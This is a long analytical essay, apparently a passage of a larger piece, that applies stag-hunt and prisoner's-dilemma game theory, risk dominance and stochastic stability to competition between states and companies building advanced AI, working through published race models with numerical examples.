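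This differs from altruism. Gold and Colman point out that caring about the other player changes nothing in Hi-Lo, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell and averaging them leaves them unchanged. In the stag hunt, altruism helps but doesn't remove the problem. If each player in the running example gives the two payoffs equal weight, R stays at 10 and P at 5, while T and S both become 4. The belief threshold falls from 5/7 to 1/7, so restraint becomes risk dominant. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and two perfectly unselfish players would race if they expected each other to.

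Sugden and Bacharach disagree about what a player should do when it isn't sure the other is reasoning as a team. Bacharach's team reasoner allows for the chance that its partner isn't one, then does whatever is best for the group on average. Suppose this chance is one half, and that a partner who doesn't reason as a team will race. Restraint then gives the pair an expected total of 14, compared with 9 if the team reasoner races. Its own expected payoff is only 5 from restraint, against 6.5 from racing, but it restrains because it aims for the highest group total. Sugden rejects this sacrifice. He thinks people reason as a team for mutual benefit, and only when they have reason to believe that the others are doing the same, for instance because of a public announcement or an established convention.

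One objection to Sugden's condition is that it makes team reasoning assume the trust it was meant to supply. A player no longer has to know whether its rival will hold back, but it has to know whether its rival thinks of the two of them as "we". That may be easier to find out, since people often know whether they are dealing with a colleague or an enemy, but it is no easier to establish by argument. Bacharach's version needs less assurance because it lets a player accept a bet that is bad for itself, which a government would struggle to justify to its citizens.

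Another question is why a rational player should identify with a group. Bacharach regards this as a matter of psychology, and suggests that games with a single outcome that is best for everyone tend to lead players to do so. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show it to be rational in the ordinary sense of choosing good means to one's ends, because the ends must belong to some agent, and the dispute is about which agent that is. They think a case for identifying with the group would have to come from morality. The standard theory has the same difficulty, since it assumes that the agent is the individual. Economists sometimes model a person as a series of momentary selves with different preferences, and few people conclude that only the present self's aims matter. If it is legitimate to treat those selves as one agent, the individual's point of view needs a defence as much as the group's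 does.

With more than two players, the best choice depends on which players see themselves as a team. Suppose a third player can stay out of a game, which gives all three players 1, or join and let the other two decide what happens. The other two can cooperate with it, which gives everyone 2, or jointly exclude it, which gives them 3 each and the third player nothing. The third player should join if all three think as one team, since everyone then gets 2 instead of 1, but it should stay out if the other two think of themselves as a pair, since they would exclude it.

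Team reasoning recommends restraint to two rivals who both know that restraint is better, if they see the problem as a shared one. Knowing that they prefer the same outcome isn't enough to make them see it that way. They could agree entirely about the payoffs and still each ask "what should I do?", in which case their choices would again depend on the belief threshold.

### Focal points and precedent

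Players can also use something other than the payoffs to coordinate, an idea that comes mainly from Schelling. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which he shared with Aumann, describes how he shifted attention from games of pure conflict, such as chess, to the mixture of common and opposed interests found in almost all decisions involving several people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked where two people should go if they had planned to meet in New York but had forgotten to say where. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called this a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it.

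Mutual restraint might be a focal point because it has the highest payoffs, but mutual racing could be one too if everybody is already racing or if both players are preoccupied with the worst case. Gold and Colman endorse a deeper objection from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, that an option can be conspicuous without giving anyone a reason to choose it. If you and I are trying to meet in New York, I go to Grand Central only because I think you will, and you go only because you think I will, so neither of us has an independent reason to go there. Salience may therefore explain how people coordinate without showing that their choices were rational.

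Focal points can also lead people to a worse outcome. Farrell and Rabin imagine two friends in a small town who want to eat together. Meeting at any of three good restaurants would give them a payoff of 3 each, and meeting at a poor one by the railway station would give them 1 each. If the station is the obvious meeting place, they will meet there and eat badly, though a short conversation would have got them a better dinner. Their interests are identical, so unlike Aumann's hunters they have no reason to doubt each other's word.

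Precedent gives a player evidence of what a rival will do, which a merely conspicuous option does not. If a rival has shown restraint in eight out of ten similar situations, a player might reasonably put the chance that it will do so again at around 80 per cent, and show restraint too. If the record is six out of ten, the player should race. This reasoning requires only the belief that the future will resemble the past, not a theory of collective rationality. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded such evidence because they wanted a solution that depended only on the mathematical structure of the game. That is a sensible aim for a general theory of rationality, but real rivals have no reason to ignore what they know about each other.

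But precedent supports whichever equilibrium came first, whether restraint or racing. Two rivals who have always raced each have good evidence that the other will race again. They could keep racing even after both come to see that restraint is better, unless something gives each of them reason to think the other will stop at the same time. A new situation may have no precedent, or it may have several conflicting ones, in which case the players have to guess which one the other has in mind.

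## When do models of an AI race make mutual restraint the safer choice?

Nobody has observed the payoffs of an AI race, so researchers derive them from assumptions about what a winner gains, what a loser suffers and how likely a catastrophe is. Most then ask whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium. This is a weaker requirement than risk dominance, because mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even when racing is the safer choice.

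### When restraint is stable

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* considers two sides that can each try to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If neither side builds one, nothing changes and both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A winner that keeps control of its ASI gets W, and the other side gets L, which is normally negative because the winner takes something from the loser. The winner loses control with probability p, whether one side races or both do, and then both sides get the catastrophe payoff D, which is also negative.

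These assumptions give the four payoffs:

R = 0

T = (1 − p)W + pD

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD

P is larger than S whenever p is below 1. Once the rival is racing, the danger of catastrophe is there anyway, and a side that joins in gets an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. What kind of game it is therefore depends on whether restraint is the best reply to restraint, which requires T to be below 0. Writing |D| for the size of D without its minus sign, the condition is:

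p|D| > (1 − p)W

Solving for p gives the stag-hunt boundary:

p > W / (W + |D|)

The essay normally sets L equal to −W, so that losing is as bad as winning is good. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma below the boundary and a stag hunt above it. The boundary is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay partly replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had written that deterrence can't work for advanced AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. In this model, the boundary reaches 50 per cent only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

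*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses q* for this boundary. This q* is a probability of catastrophe, whereas the belief threshold q* is a probability that the rival shows restraint.

One reader objected that W could be very large for decision-makers, since a leader who gets ASI quickly might escape ageing and death. The essay's author doubted that government leaders think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, the ratio of |D| to W could be much smaller for a company than for a government, and the same race could be a prisoner's dilemma between companies and a stag hunt between states.

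### When restraint is safer

The essay doesn't ask when restraint is risk dominant, but the answer follows from the gain from matching restraint and the cost of lone restraint in its model:

R − T = p|D| − (1 − p)W

P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2

D has dropped out of the cost of lone restraint, because restraining alone does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Requiring R − T to be larger than P − S gives the risk-dominance boundary:

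p|D| > (1 − p)[W + (W − L)/2]

The stag-hunt boundary has only W inside the brackets. The extra term, (W − L)/2, is what a side gives up by letting its rival win unopposed, so it grows as defeat gets worse.

| How bad a catastrophe is | Stag hunt above | Restraint safer above, if L = 0 | If L = −W | If L = −4W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | 50% | 60% | 67% | 78% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 14% | 18% | 28% |
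| 99 times as bad | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3.4% |

The 78 per cent in the top row applies to someone who thinks defeat is worse than catastrophe. The essay is right that fear of losing never turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because L doesn't affect the stag-hunt boundary. But fear of losing can still make racing the safer choice. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts p at 20 per cent is in a stag hunt whatever it thinks of defeat. Restraint is risk dominant if L = −W, but racing is risk dominant if L = −4W.

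When L = −W, the belief threshold simplifies to (1 − p)W / (p|D|). The next table uses W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90.

| p | R | T | P | S | Belief threshold | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | None: racing is always better | Mutual racing is the only equilibrium |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | 81% | Mutual racing |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% | Mutual racing |
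| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% | Mutual restraint |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −27 | −34 | 26% | Mutual restraint |

The essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more, as evidence that an agreement is feasible by the developers' own risk estimates. At an estimated risk of 12 per cent, an agreement is feasible in the sense that neither side would want to break it. But each side would need to be 81 per cent sure that the other would keep to it before joining, so a side with ordinary doubts about its rival would race.

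The risk-dominance boundary also depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Suppose one side would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced, and p is 16 per cent. With the payoffs from the table, each side gains 6 by matching the other's restraint. The stronger side loses 15.1 by restraining alone, but the weaker side loses only 1.7 because it would probably not have won the race anyway. The Nash products are 36 for restraint and about 25 for racing, so restraint is risk dominant. The weaker side loses so little by restraining alone that the stronger side can be fairly confident of its restraint. If the rivals were equal, each would lose 8.4 by restraining alone, the product for racing would be about 71, and racing would be risk dominant.

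### If restraint only slows the race

In the LessWrong model, mutual restraint means that nobody builds ASI, so neither side can lose the race. Other models assume that somebody eventually builds the technology even if both sides are careful, which makes fear of losing more important.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If both move at the same pace, they have an equal chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

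If the baseline pace counts as restraint, the gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B), before counting the danger. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with two equilibria if it is smaller. A lower B, meaning a worse second place, therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. A lower L does not have this effect in the LessWrong model.

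They don't say which of the two equilibria is safer. Under their payoffs, a country that holds back alone loses (0.5 − x)(A − B), the same amount it would gain by accelerating alone. Matching the other country's restraint gains it c minus that amount. Restraint is therefore risk dominant only when c is more than twice the gain from accelerating alone. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. Mutual restraint is then stable when c is above 2, but safer only when c is above 4. If c is 3, each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

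Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn income from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development earns more than acceleration before AGI arrives, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. If both conditions hold strongly enough, restraint can be stable even where the contest for AGI alone is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that thought AGI was a year away would have little of this incentive for restraint, since it would have almost no interim income left to protect.

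Roussel and colleagues also let the contest continue when both sides pause. Their model has these variables:

- **Capability gap:** how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (V):** how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, from 0 to 1. A safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − V.
- **Cost of uncontrolled ASI (C):** the loss both sides suffer in a catastrophe, measured against a safe win.
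- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how uncertain it is that ASI can be built and what it would take. When σ is high, a lead in capability is less decisive.
- **Safety level (s):** the chance that the winner avoids a catastrophe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.

The 0.85 reflects a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction were around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. An earlier survey found an average 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable figure given these results, but the surveys asked how advanced AI would turn out, while the model's figure should be the risk that a developer adds by racing. If careful development is also dangerous, part of the 15 per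 cent applies whether or not a developer races.

Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as a head start. With σ at 0.1, it raises an equal rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Depending on the capability gap and the cost of a catastrophe, the two sides end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

| World | What happens | Stable outcome |
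|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | A catastrophe would be so costly that both sides choose to pause | Mutual pause |
| Trust | Each side wants to pause if the other does, and to race if the other does | Mutual pause or mutual race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it | Only the laggard races |
| Preemption | Fear of being beaten outweighs fear of a catastrophe | Mutual race |

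Two formulas mark where a side changes its mind. Let k be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B stand for (1 − s)/σ. A side does better to pause against a rival that pauses if:

C ≥ kV(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

It does better to pause against a rival that races if:

C ≥ ksV(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

Between equal rivals, the Trust world lies between these two values of C. Roussel and colleagues say diplomatic trust and signalling decide what happens there, but give no rule for choosing between the two equilibria. Risk dominance provides a rule, because their payoffs determine the value of C at which R + S starts to exceed T + P. The table gives the results for equal rivals in the three settings that the paper maps.

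| V | σ | Mutual pause stable from | Pause risk dominant from | Pause better even against a racer from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 2.9 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 1.2 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 1.7 | C = 5.9 |

In the first setting, equal rivals are in the Trust world if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, but each would have to be 79 per cent sure that the other will pause before pausing itself. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, 20 per cent is enough. A smaller advantage for the winner and more uncertainty about whether ASI can be built also make pausing safer. Greater shared abundance might do the same by making defeat less bad.

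An uneven race has a different effect here than in the LessWrong model. If the frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time when both sides pause, a catastrophe cost of 3 leads to Subversion in the first setting. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 20 to 53 per cent. Under the LessWrong assumptions, the weaker side is easily persuaded to accept a mutual halt, because it would probably lose the race. A pause that preserves the frontrunner's lead offers the weaker side much less. An agreement between the United States and China could either end the race or preserve the leader's advantage, so the side that is behind has good reason to find out which it would do before agreeing.

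Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a mutual pause is small but growing, because more people see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that concern has risen but weak evidence about C, because a government can fund a safety institute while still believing that coming second would be worse than risking loss of control.

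### Does a second racer add to the danger?

In the first of Roussel and colleagues' settings, a side facing an equal rival should pause even if the rival races, assuming a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and the loser gets 0. With the same numbers in the LessWrong model, a side should still race if its rival does.

Much of the difference comes from how each model treats the risk when one side drops out. In the LessWrong model, the risk stays at 15 per cent. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a side that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its ASI would be safe if it won, so the overall risk falls from 15 to about 12 per cent. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning that comes from racing.

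The LessWrong essay assumes that whichever ASI comes first can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In a reply to a reader, its author acknowledged that if a loser's ASI could also cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint might be the only equilibrium over a wide range of p. For example, suppose each side that races has an independent 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and keep W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90. The total risk is 12 per cent if one side races and about 23 per cent if both do. A side whose rival races now expects −19.6 if it restrains and −20.3 if it races, so it should restrain even if its rival does not. Under the original assumption, with the same 12 per cent risk, a side had to be 81 per cent sure that its rival would restrain before restraint became the better choice.

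UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, two of whom work at the public policy school, in which competing companies may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. But companies in the model also choose how much to spend on safety, and one that credibly commits to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

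Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise the same difficulty. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that will certainly race, because they consider such an opponent unrealistic. In their view, a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival becomes persuaded that it must avoid being dominated or that mutual restraint is hopeless.

If that is right, a side can't rely on a single estimate of how likely its rival is to show restraint. In the running example, a side that gives its rival a fixed 60 per cent chance of restraint should race. Suppose instead that the rival watches first, and has a 60 per cent chance of showing restraint if it sees restraint but only a 20 per cent chance if it sees racing. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5.6 and restraint 6, so restraint is the better choice. This requires that the rival can see what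 the first side has done and has time to respond, so it doesn't help two governments that must commit in secret.

### How much is a lone lead worth?

The prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt readings rest on different assumptions about whether the prize for racing alone outweighs the danger of racing. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma and then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks from misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't follow its developers' intentions. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) questions whether the prize outweighs the danger, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

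Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with their prisoner's dilemma, in which R, T, P and S are 3, 4, 2 and 0, and revise it in steps. They lower P to 1 because a race would increase the risks of war and loss of control. They then lower T to 3 because the winner of a race may not be able to dominate its rivals, who could steal or copy its models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The resulting payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 make the game a stag hunt.

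Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend those last numbers only as a ranking. If they measured payoffs, the belief threshold would be one third and restraint would be risk dominant. Replacing the 0 with −5 keeps the ranking but raises the threshold to three quarters, which makes racing risk dominant. Their argument can therefore support the claim that the race is a stag hunt, but it can't show that restraint is the safer choice.

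In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, as part of the case for racing, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race disastrous. A rival that saw such a weapon coming would have reason to attack before it was finished. An ASI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Even a controlled ASI would give whoever commanded it enough power to overturn democracy at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

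Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong reply to anyone who counts the military advantage as part of the prize but forgets that it also makes an accident worse. In the LessWrong model's terms, W and |D| rise together, so a bigger prize need not make the race a prisoner's dilemma. But if ASI lets its owner dominate everyone else, L, the payoff for coming second, is also very low, and each reduction in L raises the risk-dominance boundary. A state could therefore accept their whole case, agree that mutual restraint is the best outcome, and still find racing safer.

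Katzke and Futerman propose verification. They expect an ASI project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms-control inspections have worked in the past. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt this is true only if a state is confident enough that its rival will also show restraint, so it matters whether they are right in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. With W = 10, L = −40, D = −90 and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, inspections would have to make each state about two-thirds sure that the other would stop before it had reason to stop too.

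## Why do adaptive populations settle on the safer equilibrium?

With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, mutual racing is the safer equilibrium, but arguments about ideally rational players don't settle whether anyone would end up there. In the early 1990s, game theorists instead modeled a population whose members react to recent experience and sometimes make mistakes. In a stag hunt, such a population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

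*Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) describes the usual model in evolutionary game theory. Many players meet repeatedly, and choices that have earned high payoffs become more common, because market forces drive out those who do badly or because people copy those who do well. The players could be firms, workers or consumers. They are naive, in that none considers that its own behaviour may affect what others do later, or that others are adjusting too.

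This kind of learning can bring a population to an equilibrium, but in a stag hunt it doesn't determine which one. Whether everybody shows restraint or everybody races, a player who tries the other choice alone does worse and switches back. Biologists would call both choices evolutionarily stable, because a different behavior cannot spread from a few individuals.

Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected that evolutionary stability doesn't capture a system's long-run behavior under random disturbances. The effect of one small disturbance dies out, but if disturbances never stop, enough of them will eventually coincide to push the population from one equilibrium to the other. Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability to identify the states that a population still occupies a positive share of the time as disturbances become vanishingly rare.

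### Counting mutations

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this idea to a finite population. Their model works as follows:

1. The population has a fixed number of players. At any time, some of them restrain and the rest race.
2. In each period, every player plays the game with every other player, so its average payoff depends on how many of the others restrain.
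3. The choice with the higher average payoff gains players. This can happen quickly or slowly, as long as the movement is in that direction.
4. Each player then has a small probability, ε, of mutating, which means switching regardless of the payoffs. A mutation could be a mistake, an experiment or the arrival of a newcomer who doesn't know what the others do.

In a population of 100 players with the running payoffs, the tipping point is the belief threshold q*, now read as a share of the population instead of a probability. It is 5/7, or about 71 players. Restraint spreads if more players than that restrain, and declines if fewer do.

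An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of states from which learning alone, without mutations, leads to that equilibrium. Racing's basin runs from 0 to about 71 restrainers, and restraint's basin covers the rest. Without mutations, the population would settle at the equilibrium whose basin it started in and never leave.

Mutations can move the population from one basin to the other. If everybody is racing, about 71 players have to switch to restraint at once before restraint becomes the better choice, while a move in the other direction takes about 29 switches. Spreading the mutations over several periods doesn't reduce the number needed, because learning tends to undo them in the meantime. The numbers can differ by one or two because no player plays against itself, but this matters only in a small population.

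When ε is small, the probability that 29 particular players all mutate in the same period is about ε^29, and for 71 particular players it is about ε^71. There are as many ways to pick 29 players out of 100 as there are to pick 71, because picking one group leaves the other. If C is that number, then:

Probability of leaving restraint in a given period ≈ Cε^29

Probability of leaving racing in a given period ≈ Cε^71

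Over a long time, the population must leave each equilibrium about equally often, since it can't leave restraint twice without returning in between. The share of time at restraint multiplied by the probability of leaving it therefore equals the share of time at racing multiplied by the probability of leaving that. Dividing one by the other gives:

Time at restraint / time at racing ≈ Cε^71 / Cε^29 = ε^42

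As the mutation rate ε approaches zero, so does the ratio of time spent at universal restraint to time spent at universal racing. Each time ε halves, the ratio shrinks by a factor of about four trillion. Universal racing is therefore the only one of the two states that is stochastically stable.

This calculation does not depend on how good the two equilibria are for the players. Adding 10 to both R and T would make the payoff from universal restraint four times the payoff from universal racing, but the population would still need about 71 mutations to leave racing and 29 to leave restraint. This is because players compare the payoffs of restraint and racing in the current population, rather than comparing a population of restrainers with a population of racers.

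Whether the process favours racing depends on the payoffs. If S were 4 instead of 0, q* would be 1/3. It would then take about 33 mutations to leave racing and about 67 to leave restraint, so the population would spend almost all its time at restraint.

In a stag hunt from Mailath's survey, two workers each choose high or low effort. Each gets 5 if both choose high effort, and a worker who chooses high effort alone gets 0. Low effort pays 3 whatever the other worker does, so high effort is worthwhile only if the other worker is at least 60 per cent likely to choose it too. Among 100 people working in pairs, it would take about 60 mutations to leave universal low effort and 40 to leave universal high effort. Low effort would therefore prevail in the long run, although everybody would earn more if they all chose high effort.

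### When the better equilibrium wins

The theorem of Mailath, Kandori and Rob covers symmetric games with two players, two choices and two symmetric strict Nash equilibria. In each equilibrium, both players make the same choice, and either would do worse by switching alone. If the population is large enough and one equilibrium is risk dominant, the share of time the population spends there approaches 100 per cent as the mutation rate approaches zero.

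Mailath and colleagues draw a more encouraging conclusion for games in which both choices have the same security level, meaning the same worst possible payoff. In these games, the long-run equilibrium is the payoff-dominant (also called Pareto-dominant) one.

Risk dominance and payoff dominance don't conflict when the security levels are equal. In a game with two strict equilibria of this kind, the security levels can be equal only if S equals T, so a player whose choice doesn't match the other's gets the same payoff either way. The test for risk dominance, R − T > P − S, then reduces to R > P, which is the test for payoff dominance. In the Hi-Lo game, where matching on High gives 2 and matching on Low gives 1, 100 players would need about 33 mutations to leave Low and about 67 to leave High.

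No stag hunt meets this condition, because the worst result of racing, P, is always better than the worst result of restraint, S. So the result is encouraging for people choosing between two technical standards, where a mismatch is equally useless to both sides, but not for rivals who can each protect themselves by racing.

### Learning from a sample of the past

The economist H. Peyton Young, who co-introduced stochastic stability, reached a similar result with players who know less. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different people play the same game many times, and each responds to incomplete information about others' past choices.

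The game has two roles, each with its own population, such as buyers and sellers. In every period, one member of each population plays. Before choosing, each player looks at a random sample of k of the last m choices made by people in the other role. The player usually chooses the best reply to that sample, but with a small probability chooses at random. Young (2015) explains in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that limiting the record to the last m plays reflects people's tendency to give more weight to recent events.

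The number of errors needed to upset a convention depends on which choices count as errors. Maruta and Okada (2009), in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*, count a randomly chosen action as a mistake only if it isn't the best reply to any sample the player might have seen.

Suppose that k = 10 and m = 20, that the payoffs are those of the running example, and that everybody has been racing. Every sample then contains ten races, so everybody keeps racing unless somebody makes a mistake. The switch to restraint could happen like this:

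1. By mistake, players in one role restrain eight times in a row.
2. A player in the other role happens to see a sample with all eight of these choices and two races. Eight out of ten is above the threshold of 5/7, so the player restrains. This is a best reply, so it doesn't count as a mistake.
3. The next few players in that role see similar samples and restrain too.
4. Their choices enter the record, and players in the first role begin to see samples in which most of the others restrained. They restrain as well, again without any mistake.
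5. The last races drop out of the record, and restraint is the new convention.

Seven mistakes would not be enough to move the population from racing to restraint, because with seven restraints and three races, restraint has an expected payoff of 7 and racing 7.1. The move therefore takes eight mistakes, while three are enough to move the population from restraint to racing. When the error rate ε is small, the ratio of time at restraint to time at racing is proportional to ε^8 / ε^3, or ε^5. If the error rate falls to a tenth, the ratio falls by a factor of about 100,000.

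The number of mistakes needed to end a convention depends on the sample size in this model, but on the population size in the model of Mailath, Kandori and Rob. If a thousand companies each judged their rivals by ten recent cases, three well-timed mistakes could still end a convention of restraint.

*An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) restates Young's theorem for coordination games with two players and two choices. If players sample k of the last m plays, the risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable state when k and m are large enough and k is at most half of m. The paper also calculates the long-run distribution for one such game with records of up to four plays. The risk-dominant convention was the only stable one in that game whenever players sampled at least two plays.

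When players sample only a few plays, both equilibria can take the same number of mistakes to leave, because mistakes come in whole numbers. If q* is 0.55 and players sample three plays, two mistakes are enough to leave either racing or restraint. With samples of ten, it takes six mistakes to leave racing but only five to leave restraint, so racing is the only stable convention.

The limit on k keeps players from all reacting to the same record. Suppose m and k are both 1, so that each player replies to the other side's last choice. If one side restrained and the other raced, the sides will swap choices every period and never match unless someone makes a mistake. When players see only part of the record, different samples can break the cycle. In *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024) proved that any incomplete sampling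 is enough in these games, so players can see more than half of the record as long as they don't see all of it. They also found that the degree of sampling doesn't affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

Other assumptions have a larger effect on where a population settles. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that a population whose members use samples of different sizes can settle into a state where most pairs fail to coordinate. According to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), changing the players' attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

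Young's 2015 survey describes an experiment by Gallo that tested whether people form conventions from this kind of partial information. Groups of six buyers bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units for 50 rounds. The seller's demand was the best reply to a sample of the buyers' recent demands 95 per cent of the time, and random otherwise. Each buyer saw a sample of the seller's recent demands from the buyers linked to them in a network. In one type of network, 11 of 13 groups settled on a norm, after 33 rounds on average. The buyers' share under these norms ranged from 9 to 14 units. This supports the idea that sampling can produce a convention, but only the buyers were human learners, since the seller was programmed to behave as in Young's model.

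### Resistances and trees

Counting mistakes also works in games with more than two equilibria, although there may then be several routes between them. The general method has four steps:

1. Find the states, or sets of states, that the population can't leave without a mistake. Mathematicians call the smallest such sets recurrent classes. In the models above, they are universal restraint and universal racing.
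2. For each ordered pair of classes, find the smallest number of mistakes that leads from one to the other. This number is the resistance of that transition.
3. Choose one class as the root, and draw one arrow out of every other class so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The result is a tree, and its resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.
4. Find the tree with the lowest resistance for each possible root. This lowest resistance is the root's stochastic potential, and the classes with the smallest stochastic potential are stochastically stable.

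We compare trees because a class's long-run share of time is proportional to a sum with one term for each tree that leads to it. Each term is of the order of ε raised to the tree's resistance, so as ε approaches zero, the term for the tree with the fewest mistakes outweighs all the others. The population can have many resting places when nobody makes mistakes, but only one or a few keep any weight in this limit.

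*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) illustrates the method with three norms for property in a marriage: the man owns everything, the woman owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets a payoff of 5 and the other spouse gets 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple who can't agree get nothing.

If men own everything, women will propose joint ownership once a quarter of men do, because a one-in-four chance of a payoff of 3 is worth as much as a three-in-four chance of a payoff of 1. Men would switch only if a larger share of women proposed joint ownership, so the resistance is a quarter. Similar calculations give resistances of 3/8 for moving from joint to sole ownership and 1/6 for moving from one kind of sole ownership to the other. With 24 men and 24 women, these moves require 6, 9 and 4 mistakes, respectively.

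| Root | Tree with the fewest mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | From one kind of sole ownership to the other (4), then to joint ownership (6) | 10 |
| Man owns everything | From joint ownership (9) and from the woman owning everything (4) | 13 |
| Woman owns everything | From joint ownership (9) and from the man owning everything (4) | 13 |

Joint ownership has the lowest total, so it is the stochastically stable norm. Young's explanation is that an unequal norm leaves one group so dissatisfied that a few mistakes are enough to make it try something else. He also proves that in every game of this type, where players get nothing unless they all make the same choice, the stable norms are efficient, meaning no other norm would be better for everybody. These games, like Hi-Lo, give players no safe option.

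With only two recurrent classes, each root has a single tree with a single arrow. Maruta and Okada write r(A,B) for the resistance from A to B, and state that A is the only stochastically stable equilibrium if and only if:

r(A,B) > r(B,A)

The equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is selected. Here that is racing. In the population of 100, it takes 71 mistakes to leave racing and 29 to leave restraint. When players sample ten plays, it takes 8 and 3.

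### Unequal players and larger groups

Young's model has separate roles, so the two sides can have different payoffs. A convention breaks down once mistakes in one role lead players in the other to switch. The side that switches after fewer mistakes by the other therefore determines how many are needed.

In large samples, the number of mistakes needed to leave racing is about k times the smaller of the thresholds q1* and q2*. Leaving restraint takes about k times the smaller of 1 − q1* and 1 − q2*, which is k times 1 minus the larger threshold. Restraint is the stable convention when it is harder to leave than racing:

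1 − (larger threshold) > smaller threshold

This means q1* + q2* is less than 1, which is Harsanyi and Selten's condition for restraint to be risk dominant between unequal players. Counting mistakes therefore leads to the same condition they derived from beliefs and axioms.

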